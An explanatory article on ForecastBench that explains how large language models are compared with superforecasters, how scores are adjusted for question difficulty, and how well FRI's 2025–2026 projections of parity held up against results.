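# ForecastBench: how LLMs compare with superforecasters, and when they were projected to match them

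## How does ForecastBench compare LLMs with superforecasters?

ForecastBench is a public benchmark of how well AI systems and people predict events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched it in 2024. Entrants give probabilities in answer to yes/no questions about future events, and once the outcomes are known, FRI publicly ranks entrants by how close their probabilities were. Most entrants are large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, or systems that add search tools and other software to one or more of these models. "LLM" covers both here. FRI compares them with a group of superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

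Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) presented the original design of *ForecastBench* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Older tests of LLM forecasting used questions whose answers had become known only after a model's training data ended. For example, a model whose data stop in 2022 could be asked whether a nuclear weapon would go off in 2023. Karger and colleagues saw several problems with this. The test expires once newer models are trained on news from 2023. Developers' dates for the end of their training data are estimates, and later stages of training can add newer facts. Developers also have a financial incentive to tune their models to a known test. ForecastBench asks only about future events, so the answers can't leak, but forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

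### Rounds and leaderboards

ForecastBench starts a new round every two weeks. Ten days before forecasts are due, FRI's software draws 500 questions from a bank that it refreshes every night. According to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, FRI publishes the questions at midnight UTC on the due date, and teams have until the end of that day to upload their answers. That is too little time to sensibly answer 500 questions by hand.

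Half of the 500 are dataset questions. The software writes them from templates and public data series: conflict counts, economic statistics, share prices and records listed on Wikipedia. One example from the round of 28 September 2025, given in Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, was whether the Philippines would see more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period over roughly the preceding year. Under the original design, a forecaster gives up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates from one week to ten years ahead, and each date is scored separately.

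The other 250 are market questions, which FRI takes from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people have already bet or voted on the answer. An example from the same round was whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Each market question needs only one probability. Entrants on the main ranking also see the market price. This is the platform's own probability on the day FRI drew the questions, so it is usually about ten days old.

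Every night the software looks up which events have happened, scores the forecasts and updates the rankings. Market and dataset questions each make up half of the overall score.

FRI keeps three rankings, the main one being the tournament leaderboard. It combines both question types and allows outside submissions, search tools, extra training and several models working together. The baseline leaderboard ranks plain models, with no tools or supplied market price, to show progress in the models themselves. FRI plans to retire the baseline leaderboard, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis that recomputes the scores from FRI's public code and data.

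A new system waits 50 days before it joins the tournament leaderboard, because analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) showed that earlier rankings are too unstable. Even after 50 days, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there, according to Dominus's summary of that analysis. In the meantime, a system can appear on the preliminary leaderboard once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which typically takes around ten days, according to FRI's July 2026 article *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The preliminary leaderboard leaves out market questions, which make up half of the test, so a system can outrank the superforecasters there before it has been scored on any of them.

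### The human round of July 2024

All the human forecasts come from a single round, due on 21 July 2024. FRI gave people 200 questions drawn from the set that the LLMs received. Unlike today's set, that one had 1,000 questions, half of which paired two events and asked for the probability of each combination. FRI did not give people the paired questions because experts' time is expensive.

FRI recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and the survey platform Prolific. Each spent about an hour on 20 random questions, so every question got at least 40 answers. The 39 superforecasters had nine days. They too began with 20 random questions each, working alone. About halfway through, FRI let them see and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons, and answer more questions if they wished. At least three superforecasters, and eight on average, answered each question.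 They also saw the supplied market price, as the LLMs on the tournament leaderboard do.

For each question, FRI takes the median, or middle, of the superforecasters' forecasts. If five superforecasters answered 5%, 10%, 12%, 20% and 60%, the median would be 12%, and the outlier at 60% would not raise it. The leaderboard scores this median as if it came from one forecaster. An LLM that matches its score has therefore matched a small group after discussion, which is harder than matching one typical superforecaster working alone.

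Some of the 200 questions have not resolved yet. Dominus counted 90 market questions in the human set, of which 57 had resolved by 11 August 2026, and 521 resolved dataset questions. The dataset count exceeds 200 because each forecast date counts as a separate question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reproduces a copy of the leaderboard from 20 April 2026 with nearly the same counts, 56 and 521. The market and dataset halves have equal weight in the overall score, so one resolved market question counts about nine times as much as one resolved dataset question. FRI announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

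### Brier score and Brier Index

The basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. FRI averages the scores over questions.

Squaring the error means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, a property statisticians call properness. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who answers 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who rounds up to 100% can expect a worse score of 0.30, because that forecast scores 1 in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen.

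Few people have a feel for squared probabilities, though, and in March 2026 FRI made a converted version its main measure. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The superforecasters' Brier score was then 0.086. Subtracting its square root, about 0.293, from 1 gives an index of about 70.7%. FRI's published figure is 70.6%, and the difference comes from rounding the 0.086. Someone who gave a 70.6% chance to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that did not would earn the same index. The index is not the share of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who answered 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every event that did not would be on the right side every time but have an index of only 51%.

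FRI at first described the index as strictly proper, until readers pointed out that it is not. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the error in percentage points. For the event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who honestly answered 70% could expect to score 58, while one who answered 100% could expect 70. Over many questions, this advantage for overconfidence almost disappears because FRI takes the square root only after averaging. For the same reason, switching to the index did not change the rankings, though it moved FRI's projected date for parity two months later.

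The order of these steps explains why the superforecasters' overall index on 20 April 2026 was 70.9, even though their market index of 80.3 and dataset index of 63.9 average 72.1. Averaging the Brier scores behind the two indices (0.0388 and 0.1303) gives 0.0846, which converts to the published 70.9. The leaderboard's 95% confidence interval was 62.6 to 65.2 for the dataset index. The interval for the market index was wider, from 76.3 to 85.8, because that index was based on only 56 questions.

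### Correcting for difficulty

A raw Brier score depends heavily on question difficulty, so a forecaster with easy questions can score better than a stronger one with hard questions. Murphy attributes 62% of the variance in performance to differences in question difficulty. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which used seven models, attributes 85.2% to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely, but the question's share is clearly much larger.

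This did no harm in the original paper, where people and LLMs answered the same 200 questions. It became a problem as new models arrived. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shares no questions with the superforecasters, and neither does any later model. FRI therefore adjusts every score:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions

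The last term, which is the same for everybody, puts the result back on the familiar scale, so that a forecaster who answers every question with 50% still gets 0.25. The comparison depends on how FRI measures difficulty, which differs between the two question types.

The tournament leaderboard measures a market question's difficulty by the market's Brier score. If the market gave an event a 60% chance and it happened, the market's score would be 0.16. A forecaster who answered 70% would score 0.09, which counts as 0.07 better than the market. If the market had been at 90%, its score would have been 0.01, and the same 70% forecast would count as 0.08 worse. FRI uses the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is about ten days more recent than the price it supplies. It told Dominus that this is the right reference for entrants with tools, because they can look up current information.

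The comparison between 2024 and 2026 thus relies on the crowd forecasts on the platforms. It assumes that beating the crowd by a given margin is equally hard on every set of questions. Dominus tested part of this assumption and found that it fails in general, because forecasters do best against the market where the market is least certain. But the effect on the human score is tiny. On the resolved market questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.0173 lower than the market's, and reweighting their questions to resemble the whole pool changes that margin to 0.0179. This test covers the mix of questions but cannot rule out that the crowds have become better or worse since 2024.

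Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' results. It uses a standard statistical method called a two-way fixed effects model. This treats each Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and some noise, and estimates the numbers that best fit all the results.

An invented example shows how this allows a comparison between forecasters who answered different questions. On the questions of July 2024, the superforecasters score 0.10 and an LLM called A scores 0.14. A year later, on new questions, A scores 0.18 and a newer LLM, B, scores 0.15. A has not changed, so the new questions must be harder by 0.04. B would therefore have scored about 0.11 on the old questions, about 0.01 worse than the superforecasters. Comparing the raw scores of 0.15 and 0.10 would have made the gap look five times as large.

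This comparison depends on A's ability staying the same over time. If A gets worse because its knowledge becomes outdated, the new questions look harder than they are and B gets too much credit. FRI guards against this by excluding models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. The method also assumes that a harder question is harder by the same amount for every forecaster, human or LLM. That is a strong assumption, because LLMs can work through long data series far faster than people can.

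FRI has tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for the adjusted scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores, where 1 means a perfect ordering. The adjustment is therefore far better than none, but it is still an extrapolation. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged this for GPT-4.5, which they had compared with the superforecasters entirely through intermediate models. The superforecasters' predictions date from July 2024, so each new generation of LLMs adds another step to the comparison. FRI warned in July 2026 that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

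### Why the superforecasters' score moves

The superforecasters' published scores have changed even though their forecasts were made once and never altered. The original paper reported a raw Brier score of 0.096, which partly relied on market prices for questions that were still open. FRI's adjusted score was 0.081 in October 2025 and 0.086 in March 2026.

The cause is clearest in the market index. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, correctly cited the index as 80.3 in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* in April 2026, but by August it had fallen to 75.6. Dominus traced the fall to a 36.9% rise in the average difficulty of all market questions, which is the last term of the adjustment.

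| Market questions | 9 April 2026 | 11 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of all market questions | about 0.056 | 0.0769 |
| Sum of the two | about 0.039 | 0.0596 |
| Published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The first row hardly changes because scores are fixed once a question resolves. Over the 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. One more question resolved in July, with a marginal effect. The second row increases whenever newer questions in the pool turn out harder for the markets, and today's average question is harder than April's. The published index in effect estimates how the superforecasters would score on today's average question if they kept the same margin over the market.

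Dataset scores can also change, because FRI re-estimates the difficulty of those questions as results come in. The baseline leaderboard gives an idea of how often, since FRI applies the same statistical method to its market questions. All 2,987 market-question estimates on that leaderboard changed within five days in August, while none on the tournament leaderboard did.

On any one day the average-difficulty term is the same for every entrant, so a change in it can alter the gaps between scores but not the ranking. A forecaster who had submitted the due date's market price would have had an index of 76.3 in April and 72.3 in August. The superforecasters' lead over that forecaster shrank from 4.0 points to 3.3, though neither had made a new forecast. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same day's leaderboard, and a gap that narrows between two dates is not by itself evidence that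 the LLMs improved.

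## How did the gap change from 2024 to 2026?

In the first results, the superforecasters' overall Brier score was 0.026 better than the best LLM's. By July 2026, their lead had shrunk to 0.010 or less, and one LLM system had passed them on market questions, though not by a statistically significant margin.

| Date | Questions and measure | Superforecaster median | Best LLM | Superforecasters' lead in Brier score |
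|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 round | All, raw Brier score | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | All, difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| January 2026 | All, difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.085 | 0.102 | 0.017 |
| March 2026 | All, Brier Index | 70.6 | 67.9 | 0.017 |
| April 2026 | Market only, Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.8 | 0.020 |
| 6 July 2026 | All, Brier Index | 69.3 | 67.7 or more | 0.010 or less |
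| August 2026 | Market only, Brier Index | 75.6 | 76.6 | −0.005 |

FRI changed its measure twice over this period, so the last column gives every lead as a difference in Brier score. These leads are easier to compare across dates than the scores are, because the average-difficulty term cancels out, but they can still change as more questions resolve.

### The first results

Karger and colleagues tested 17 LLMs in 2024, using several kinds of prompt. On the questions that people also answered, the superforecaster median had a Brier score of 0.096. The public median had 0.121, practically level with the best LLM, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.122. The superforecasters' lead over both the public and Claude was statistically significant (p < 0.001), meaning that if there were no real difference in accuracy, chance would produce a lead at least that large less than once in a thousand times.

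The p-value is small even though the 95% confidence intervals for the superforecasters (0.076 to 0.116) and Claude (0.099 to 0.146) overlap. Both answered the same questions, and a hard question worsens both scores. The p-value is based on the difference between their scores on each question, which removes much of this shared difficulty. Newer LLMs have answered different questions, so FRI can now only approximate this paired comparison through its difficulty adjustment.

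Claude beat the public on dataset questions, with 0.138 against 0.153, but lost to it on market questions, with 0.107 against 0.089. The superforecasters beat both, with 0.118 on dataset questions and 0.074 on market questions. Claude made these forecasts with the market price supplied. Without the price, its best overall score was 0.136. With recent news articles as well as the price, it scored 0.127, slightly worse than with the price alone.

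The LLMs did especially badly on the paired questions that FRI left out of the human round. To estimate how people would have done, Karger and colleagues combined the human forecasts for the two events as if the events were independent. This probably understates human accuracy, since a person could have allowed for a link between, say, a recession and a fall in share prices. Even so, with the paired questions included, the superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 0.130, a gap about twice the one in the table. FRI has since dropped the paired questions, so we can't tell from the later standings whether LLMs have caught up on them.

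### October 2025 to April 2026

Bastani and colleagues reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best LLM, GPT-4.5, as of October 2025. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. The remaining gap of 0.020 between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was smaller than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower.

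The public's median forecast fell from second place, behind only the superforecasters, to 22nd in a year. That drop overstates how many different models had passed it, because FRI enters the same model more than once with different prompts. In the first results, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held four of the top ten places. Still, several LLMs were now more accurate than the public median, while none had been in 2024.

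The superforecasters still led on both question types. OpenAI's o3 was the best LLM on dataset questions, and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions, where it mostly copied the market price it was given. FRI ran all these models with simple prompts and no access to news, so a system with better prompts or access to news would probably do better.

FRI opened the tournament leaderboard to outside teams that month. In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that entries from two of these teams, the AI company xAI and the forecasting company Cassi AI, were tied for second place. They were 0.017 behind the superforecasters and ahead of FRI's own runs of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

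xAI's method was simple. It gave a preview version of its model Grok 4.20 the question, along with web search, search of posts on X and a tool for running Python code. The model made eight separate forecasts and xAI averaged them, which evens out some of the random variation between attempts.

Cassi's system works in several stages:

1. It breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
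2. It retrieves current information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models make forecasts from what remains. In this entry they were o3 and GPT-5.
4. Another LLM analyses their reasoning and gives a final probability.

On market questions, there is a further step that can adjust the forecast when it is far from the market price.

Cassi's entry outranked FRI's plain runs of the same two models, so the search, combination and adjustment it added probably account for much of its advantage. But xAI reached that score with one model and standard tools, so a complicated pipeline was evidently not required.

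LLM progress had not necessarily stopped between October and January, even though the best LLM score in January, 0.102, was no better than GPT-4.5's 0.101 in October. The two new entries were in second place in January, so GPT-4.5's own score must have been worse than 0.102 by then. Scores had drifted for everyone, including the superforecasters, whose score went from 0.081 to about 0.085.

The same two entries still led among LLMs in March, when Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the Brier Index. The superforecasters scored 70.6% on the index, and the two entries scored 67.9%. The superforecasters' lead in Brier score was still 0.017.

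That month, four entries from Google DeepMind rose above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By 13 April, three had fallen back below the superforecasters as more questions resolved. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result, called the apparent parity "noise in a small sample". That is a reasonable description of the three that fell back, but the fourth stayed above. FRI later wrote that AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, though it gave no scores for that month.

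Superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions in April, with an index of 80.3 against 75.8 for the best LLM. The LLM's Brier score was about 50% higher than theirs, and its index was slightly below the 76.3 that a forecaster would have earned by submitting the market price from the day forecasts were due.

### The announcement of July 2026

The top LLMs were much closer by early July. *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), by the AI forecasting company Lightning Rod, gives the standings of 6 July. The superforecaster median was first overall with an index of 69.3, and Lightning Rod's own model, Foresight-v3, was fourth with 67.7. The leaderboard no longer showed the superforecasters as significantly better than the top handful of LLMs. Foresight-v3 runs on a single graphics processor, so a system didn't need to be large to get this close.

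On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters. Parity here means that the difference in overall score was too small to be statistically significant. FRI gave these p-values for systems from three companies:

| System | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two submissions | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

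A one-sided p-value measures the evidence that the superforecasters are better. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would give the superforecasters a lead at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the other systems, the figure is about 14% to 16%. Researchers usually call a difference significant only when this figure is below 5%.

None of the four comparisons comes near that threshold, but this does not show that the systems match the superforecasters. The human score is based on fewer than 60 resolved market questions, so the test could easily miss a small real gap. The evidence for equality is strongest for Cassi, while the results for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems still lean towards the superforecasters.

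The superforecaster median was almost certainly still first overall that day. An exact tie would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.5, and all four p-values are lower, which implies that the superforecasters scored better each time. On the tournament leaderboard, FRI claimed that an LLM outranked the superforecasters only on market questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces FRI's X post from the same day, which shows a table with the superforecaster median in the top row.

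On market questions, however, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median, the first time FRI had reported this for any LLM. One anonymous entry also ranked above the median. FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like forecasting skill because they often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions favour systems that can look up a lot of data and work out how often something usually happens.

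Cassi told FRI that it had kept the basic design from January but had improved how the system gathers and organises information and made better use of relevant data sources. According to Dominus, an LLM first passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June. Cassi's entry is called Cassi-2026-05-10, and 29 June is 50 days after 10 May. The entry therefore seems to have taken the lead as soon as FRI's waiting period allowed it onto the tournament leaderboard, and the forecasts behind that lead were seven weeks old.

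The third result was that seventeen newer submissions were now above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Until very recently, Google DeepMind's green-tree had been the only one. The top three all came from the company Torchcast, which says its system uses several AI agents to analyse a question, collect evidence and produce different perspectives on the answer before arriving at a final probability. The system combines commercially available LLMs with models that Torchcast trained itself. The design is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell which part is responsible for the results.

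FRI expected many of the 17 to stay ahead on dataset questions when they joined the tournament leaderboard, because its analysis had found early results on those questions to be robust. The three Google DeepMind entries that fell back in spring are a reason for some caution. The 17 results are also not independent, because teams can enter several versions of one system and every entry is compared with the same human score. Entries from the same round also answer the same questions, so if FRI overestimated how hard those questions were, all of them would move up together.

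FRI itself raised several caveats, the first being the age of the superforecasters' forecasts. Results also depend partly on which events occur, so they could change as more questions resolve. Many of the 95% confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and FRI wrote that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. FRI also noted that the superforecaster median is only a reference point. AI systems could exceed it, so the benchmark can still measure progress after they reach it.

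### After July 2026

The latest scores available are Dominus's figures for 10 and 11 August 2026, which cover only market questions. Cassi had an index of 76.6 and the superforecasters had 75.6. Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's on the questions it answered (95% confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), while the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better on theirs (0.0016 to 0.0354). The intervals largely overlap, so Cassi's lead could easily be due to chance.

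The change since April is much larger than that difference. The superforecasters' margin over the market was the same in April and August, so the drift in their published index can't explain why they lost the lead. In April the best LLM was slightly less accurate than the market price on the day forecasts were due, but by August the best LLM was clearly more accurate. LLMs had therefore improved on market questions, although Cassi's wide interval leaves the size of the improvement uncertain.

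Overall scores are harder to find for this period, and the last are from early July. In November, after talking to FRI staff, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The most recent ForecastBench result he cited was the July announcement. "Equal or beat" is a stronger claim than FRI had made from the overall scores.

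As of early December 2026, FRI does not appear to have published results from the new superforecaster round it had planned for autumn. It also planned to update the dataset questions that autumn and to add quantile questions, which ask for a number instead of a yes/no probability. For example, a question might ask what change in Apple's share price has only a 5% chance of being exceeded within a week.

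A new round would let FRI compare people and current LLMs on the same questions, as it did in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, objects that another one-off round would only "reset the clock", because the human forecasts would immediately start to age. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing competition in which people and AI systems both update their forecasts as events develop. This would keep the human forecasts current, but superforecasters' time would become a continuing expense.

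## When did FRI project parity, and how did the projections hold up?

Between October 2025 and March 2026, FRI published four projections of when the best LLM would equal the superforecasters' overall score. Two gave November 2026, and the other two gave March and May 2027. FRI's July 2026 announcement came four to ten months before those dates, but it was based on differences that were not statistically significant. The overall scores, which FRI's projections were about, were not yet equal.

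### How FRI extrapolates

FRI fits a straight line to the scores of LLMs that set a new best when they appeared, plotted against each LLM's date. The projected parity date is when the line reaches the superforecasters' score. An LLM's date is its release date or, for an outside entry, the date the team ran it.

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best LLM's Brier score was improving by about 0.016 a year. GPT-4.5 was then 0.020 behind the superforecasters. At that rate, closing the gap would take 0.020 / 0.016 = 1.25 years, or 15 months. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so a projection from that date would put parity in May 2026.

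FRI projected parity six months later, in November 2026, because it used a fitted line, which runs through the middle of the points and need not pass through the latest one. November 2026 is 21 months after GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, and a line falling by 0.016 a year falls by 0.028 in that time. To reach the superforecasters' 0.081, the line must have stood at about 0.109 when GPT-4.5 was released. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, well ahead of the trend. Under FRI's method that lead is temporary, while the simpler calculation assumes that later models will keep it.

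Each projection has a 95% confidence interval, which for this one ran from December 2025 to January 2028. Kučinskas and colleagues explain that these intervals cover uncertainty in fitting a line to only a few models over about two years, since somewhat different scores would have given a different line. The intervals do not cover the possibility that progress stops being linear, so the chance that the true date falls outside them is more than 5%, though nobody has estimated how much more.

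Progress can't stay linear forever. If the best LLM's October 2025 score of 0.102 fell by 0.016 a year, it would reach zero in early 2032, which would require certain and correct forecasts on every question. The projections only need the line to hold as far as the superforecasters' score, but even that is open to doubt. Bastani and colleagues warned that the last stretch might be the hardest. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, considers the possibility that top humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. It cites a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3–6% on sports results and film revenues. If ForecastBench's questions leave similarly little room for improvement, LLMs' progress should slow near the superforecasters' level, and a straight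 line would give too early a date.

### The projected dates

FRI first extrapolated from computing power instead of time. In the original paper, Karger and colleagues projected that LLMs could match the superforecasters' score once a developer used about 6.49 × 10²⁶ operations to train one. The 95% interval ran from 9.69 × 10²⁵ to 8.65 × 10²⁸, a range of almost 900 to 1. The forum post *Forecasting AI Forecasting* estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and says that the largest training runs were growing 4.9-fold a year. At that pace, a model would have passed the central estimate by about May 2025. LLMs were still clearly behind in October, so the central estimate was too low. The upper end of the interval corresponds to about the middle of 2028, so the interval is too wide for the October result to contradict the projection as a whole.

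The later projections all use dates:

| Published | Questions and measure | Projected date of equal scores | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | All, Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| October 2025 | Dataset, Brier score | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 |
| October 2025 | Market, Brier score | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 |
| January 2026 | All, Brier score | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 |
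| January 2026 | Dataset, Brier score | June 2026 | none given |
| January 2026 | Market, Brier score | August 2026 | none given |
| March 2026 | All, Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 |
| March 2026 | All, Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 |

FRI's October projections had LLMs matching the superforecasters on both dataset and market questions by June 2026 but overall only in November, even though the overall score is the average of the other two. This would be impossible if FRI had fitted all three lines to the same models. The overall line would then be the average of the other two and would reach the superforecasters between March and June. At FRI's rates of 0.020 a year on dataset questions and 0.015 on market questions, that would happen around the beginning of May.

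FRI didn't comment on the discrepancy, but the likely reason is that each line follows the best models on its own measure, such as o3 for dataset questions and GPT-4.5 for market questions. To match the superforecasters overall, a single LLM has to be good at both, which takes longer than having a different model match them on each type of question. The January dates show the same pattern.

The market projection was the least certain of the October set. Its interval covers almost four years and begins seven months before FRI published it, though the superforecasters were still ahead during those months. The trend line was also a poor guide to forecasting skill, because GPT-4.5 ranked where it did mostly by copying the supplied market price. An LLM can gain from that only once, and to keep improving it has to beat the price, as the superforecasters did. On the baseline leaderboard, where FRI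 withheld the price, LLMs were improving more than twice as fast, at 0.036 a year. In January, Bastani and colleagues moved the market date back by five months, to August 2026, and left the dataset date at June.

By early March, the projected date for overall parity had moved from November 2026 to March 2027 on the same measure. FRI gave no reason, and the leading scores don't explain the change. In both months, the Cassi and xAI entries were the best LLMs and trailed the superforecasters by 0.017. FRI had planned to add GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in late February, but neither took the lead. The general drift in published scores can't explain the change either, because it moves the trend line and the superforecasters' score by the same amount.

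The remaining explanation for the four-month delay is that the rest of the trend line changed, either because older models' scores moved as more questions resolved or because FRI used a different set of models. A projection from the newest models alone would have given November 2026. Judging by the scores in the March post, the best LLM improved by about 0.016 in the year to October 2025, and at that rate a gap of 0.017 takes just under 13 months to close. Four months of progress is only about 0.005 on the Brier scale, so a small revision to a few older scores could have caused the delay.

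The switch to the Brier Index added the other two months, moving the projection from March to May 2027. Because the index uses the square root of the Brier score, steady improvement in Brier score appears as accelerating improvement on the index. When an LLM's Brier score improves from 0.119 to 0.103, its index rises by 2.4 points, from 65.5 to 67.9. The same improvement again, to 0.087, raises the index by 2.6 points, to 70.5. A straight line fitted to the index misses this acceleration, so it projects a later parity date. Kučinskas and colleagues called the shift a "modeling artifact" and had no strong evidence that progress is closer to linear on one scale than on the other.

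### How the dates compare with events

July 2026 lies inside the interval of every overall projection. That is a weak test, since each interval is about two years wide and someone who had simply guessed "within the next two years" would also have been right. The central dates say more, but the result depends on the meaning of parity:

| Projection | Central date | Difference no longer significant | Equal scores |
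|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, October 2025 and January 2026 | November 2026 | Yes, by July 2026 | Not in the July 2026 standings |
| All questions, March 2026 | March or May 2027 | Yes, by July 2026 | Not in the July 2026 standings |
| Dataset questions | June 2026 | Yes, by May 2026 | Yes, by July 2026 at the latest |
| Market questions, October 2025 | March 2026 | Yes, by the end of June 2026 | Yes, on 29 June 2026 |
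| Market questions, January 2026 | August 2026 | Yes, by the end of June 2026 | Yes, on 29 June 2026 |

An LLM that is catching up with the superforecasters stops being significantly worse some time before it matches their score. In the 6 July standings, Lightning Rod's model was 0.010 behind the superforecasters overall, a gap that was no longer significant on the leaderboard. At a rate of 0.016 a year, that gap is more than seven months of progress. The July announcement is therefore about what you would expect if scores were due to be equal around the end of 2026, and it doesn't show that FRI's November date was too late.

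The October line can also be checked against later LLMs. Extended to October 2025, when xAI ran its entry, the line implies that the best LLM would be 0.017 behind the superforecasters, and xAI's entry was 0.017 behind. For mid-May 2026, the latest a team could have submitted an entry ranked on 6 July, the line implies a gap of 0.008. The actual gap was 0.010 or less, and Cassi's was probably much smaller. If the uncertainty was similar for all the systems, the Forecasting Research Institute's p-values (0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for the others) imply that Cassi's gap was about a fifth of the others'. LLMs had therefore kept up with the October line and had probably moved ahead of it by May. The March 2026 dates, which assumed slower progress, look too late.

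The November projection cannot be checked yet, even though November is over. It refers to an LLM that appears in that month, and FRI waits 50 days before adding an LLM to the tournament leaderboard, so such an LLM would join in late December or January. A system that reached parity before then would be ahead of the projection.

On dataset questions, the June 2026 projection was accurate to within a few months. FRI dated parity to May but did not say whether it meant equal scores. By July, LLMs had met that stricter standard on the preliminary leaderboard. Parity could even be dated to March, when Google DeepMind entries took the lead on that leaderboard, because one of them kept it.

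The market dates are the easiest to score because Dominus gives the exact day an LLM first took the lead, 29 June 2026. That was about three months later than FRI had projected in October and one to two months earlier than it had projected in January. In April, after the first projected date had passed, the superforecasters still had a clear lead. However, Cassi's entry dates from 10 May, and FRI's line would plot it at that date. By that count, the October projection was about two months too early and the January one about three months too late. Both errors are small for a line whose interval ran to the end of 2028, and luck probably played a part.

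### Other forecasts of parity

FRI's October post began with a disagreement between Nate Silver, a statistician best known for election forecasts, and Tyler Cowen, an economist. On a podcast shortly before, Silver had said that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, or until about 2035 to 2040. Cowen had said one to two years, or roughly late 2026 to late 2027. FRI judged that its data favoured Cowen. According to Alexander in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, others who relied on trend lines had also long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

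Silver and Cowen were talking about forecasting in general, so ForecastBench alone can't settle the matter. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate comparison in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, so it needs no adjustment for difficulty and no human forecasts from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best AI systems scored against a team of ten professionals. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

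| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far from significant (two-sided p = 0.935). Individual professionals still had an advantage. Four of the ten beat every single AI system, but they held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Both comparisons put AI roughly level with strong human forecasters within about a year of Silver's and Cowen's conversation. Cowen's range was about right, while Silver's now looks far too long.

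The Metaculus scores also show that straight-line projections can be unreliable. A line fitted to the first four seasons would have shown AI falling further behind, just before the gap almost disappeared. These scores vary more than ForecastBench's because the questions and entrants change from season to season, but FRI's method might still have failed badly on them.

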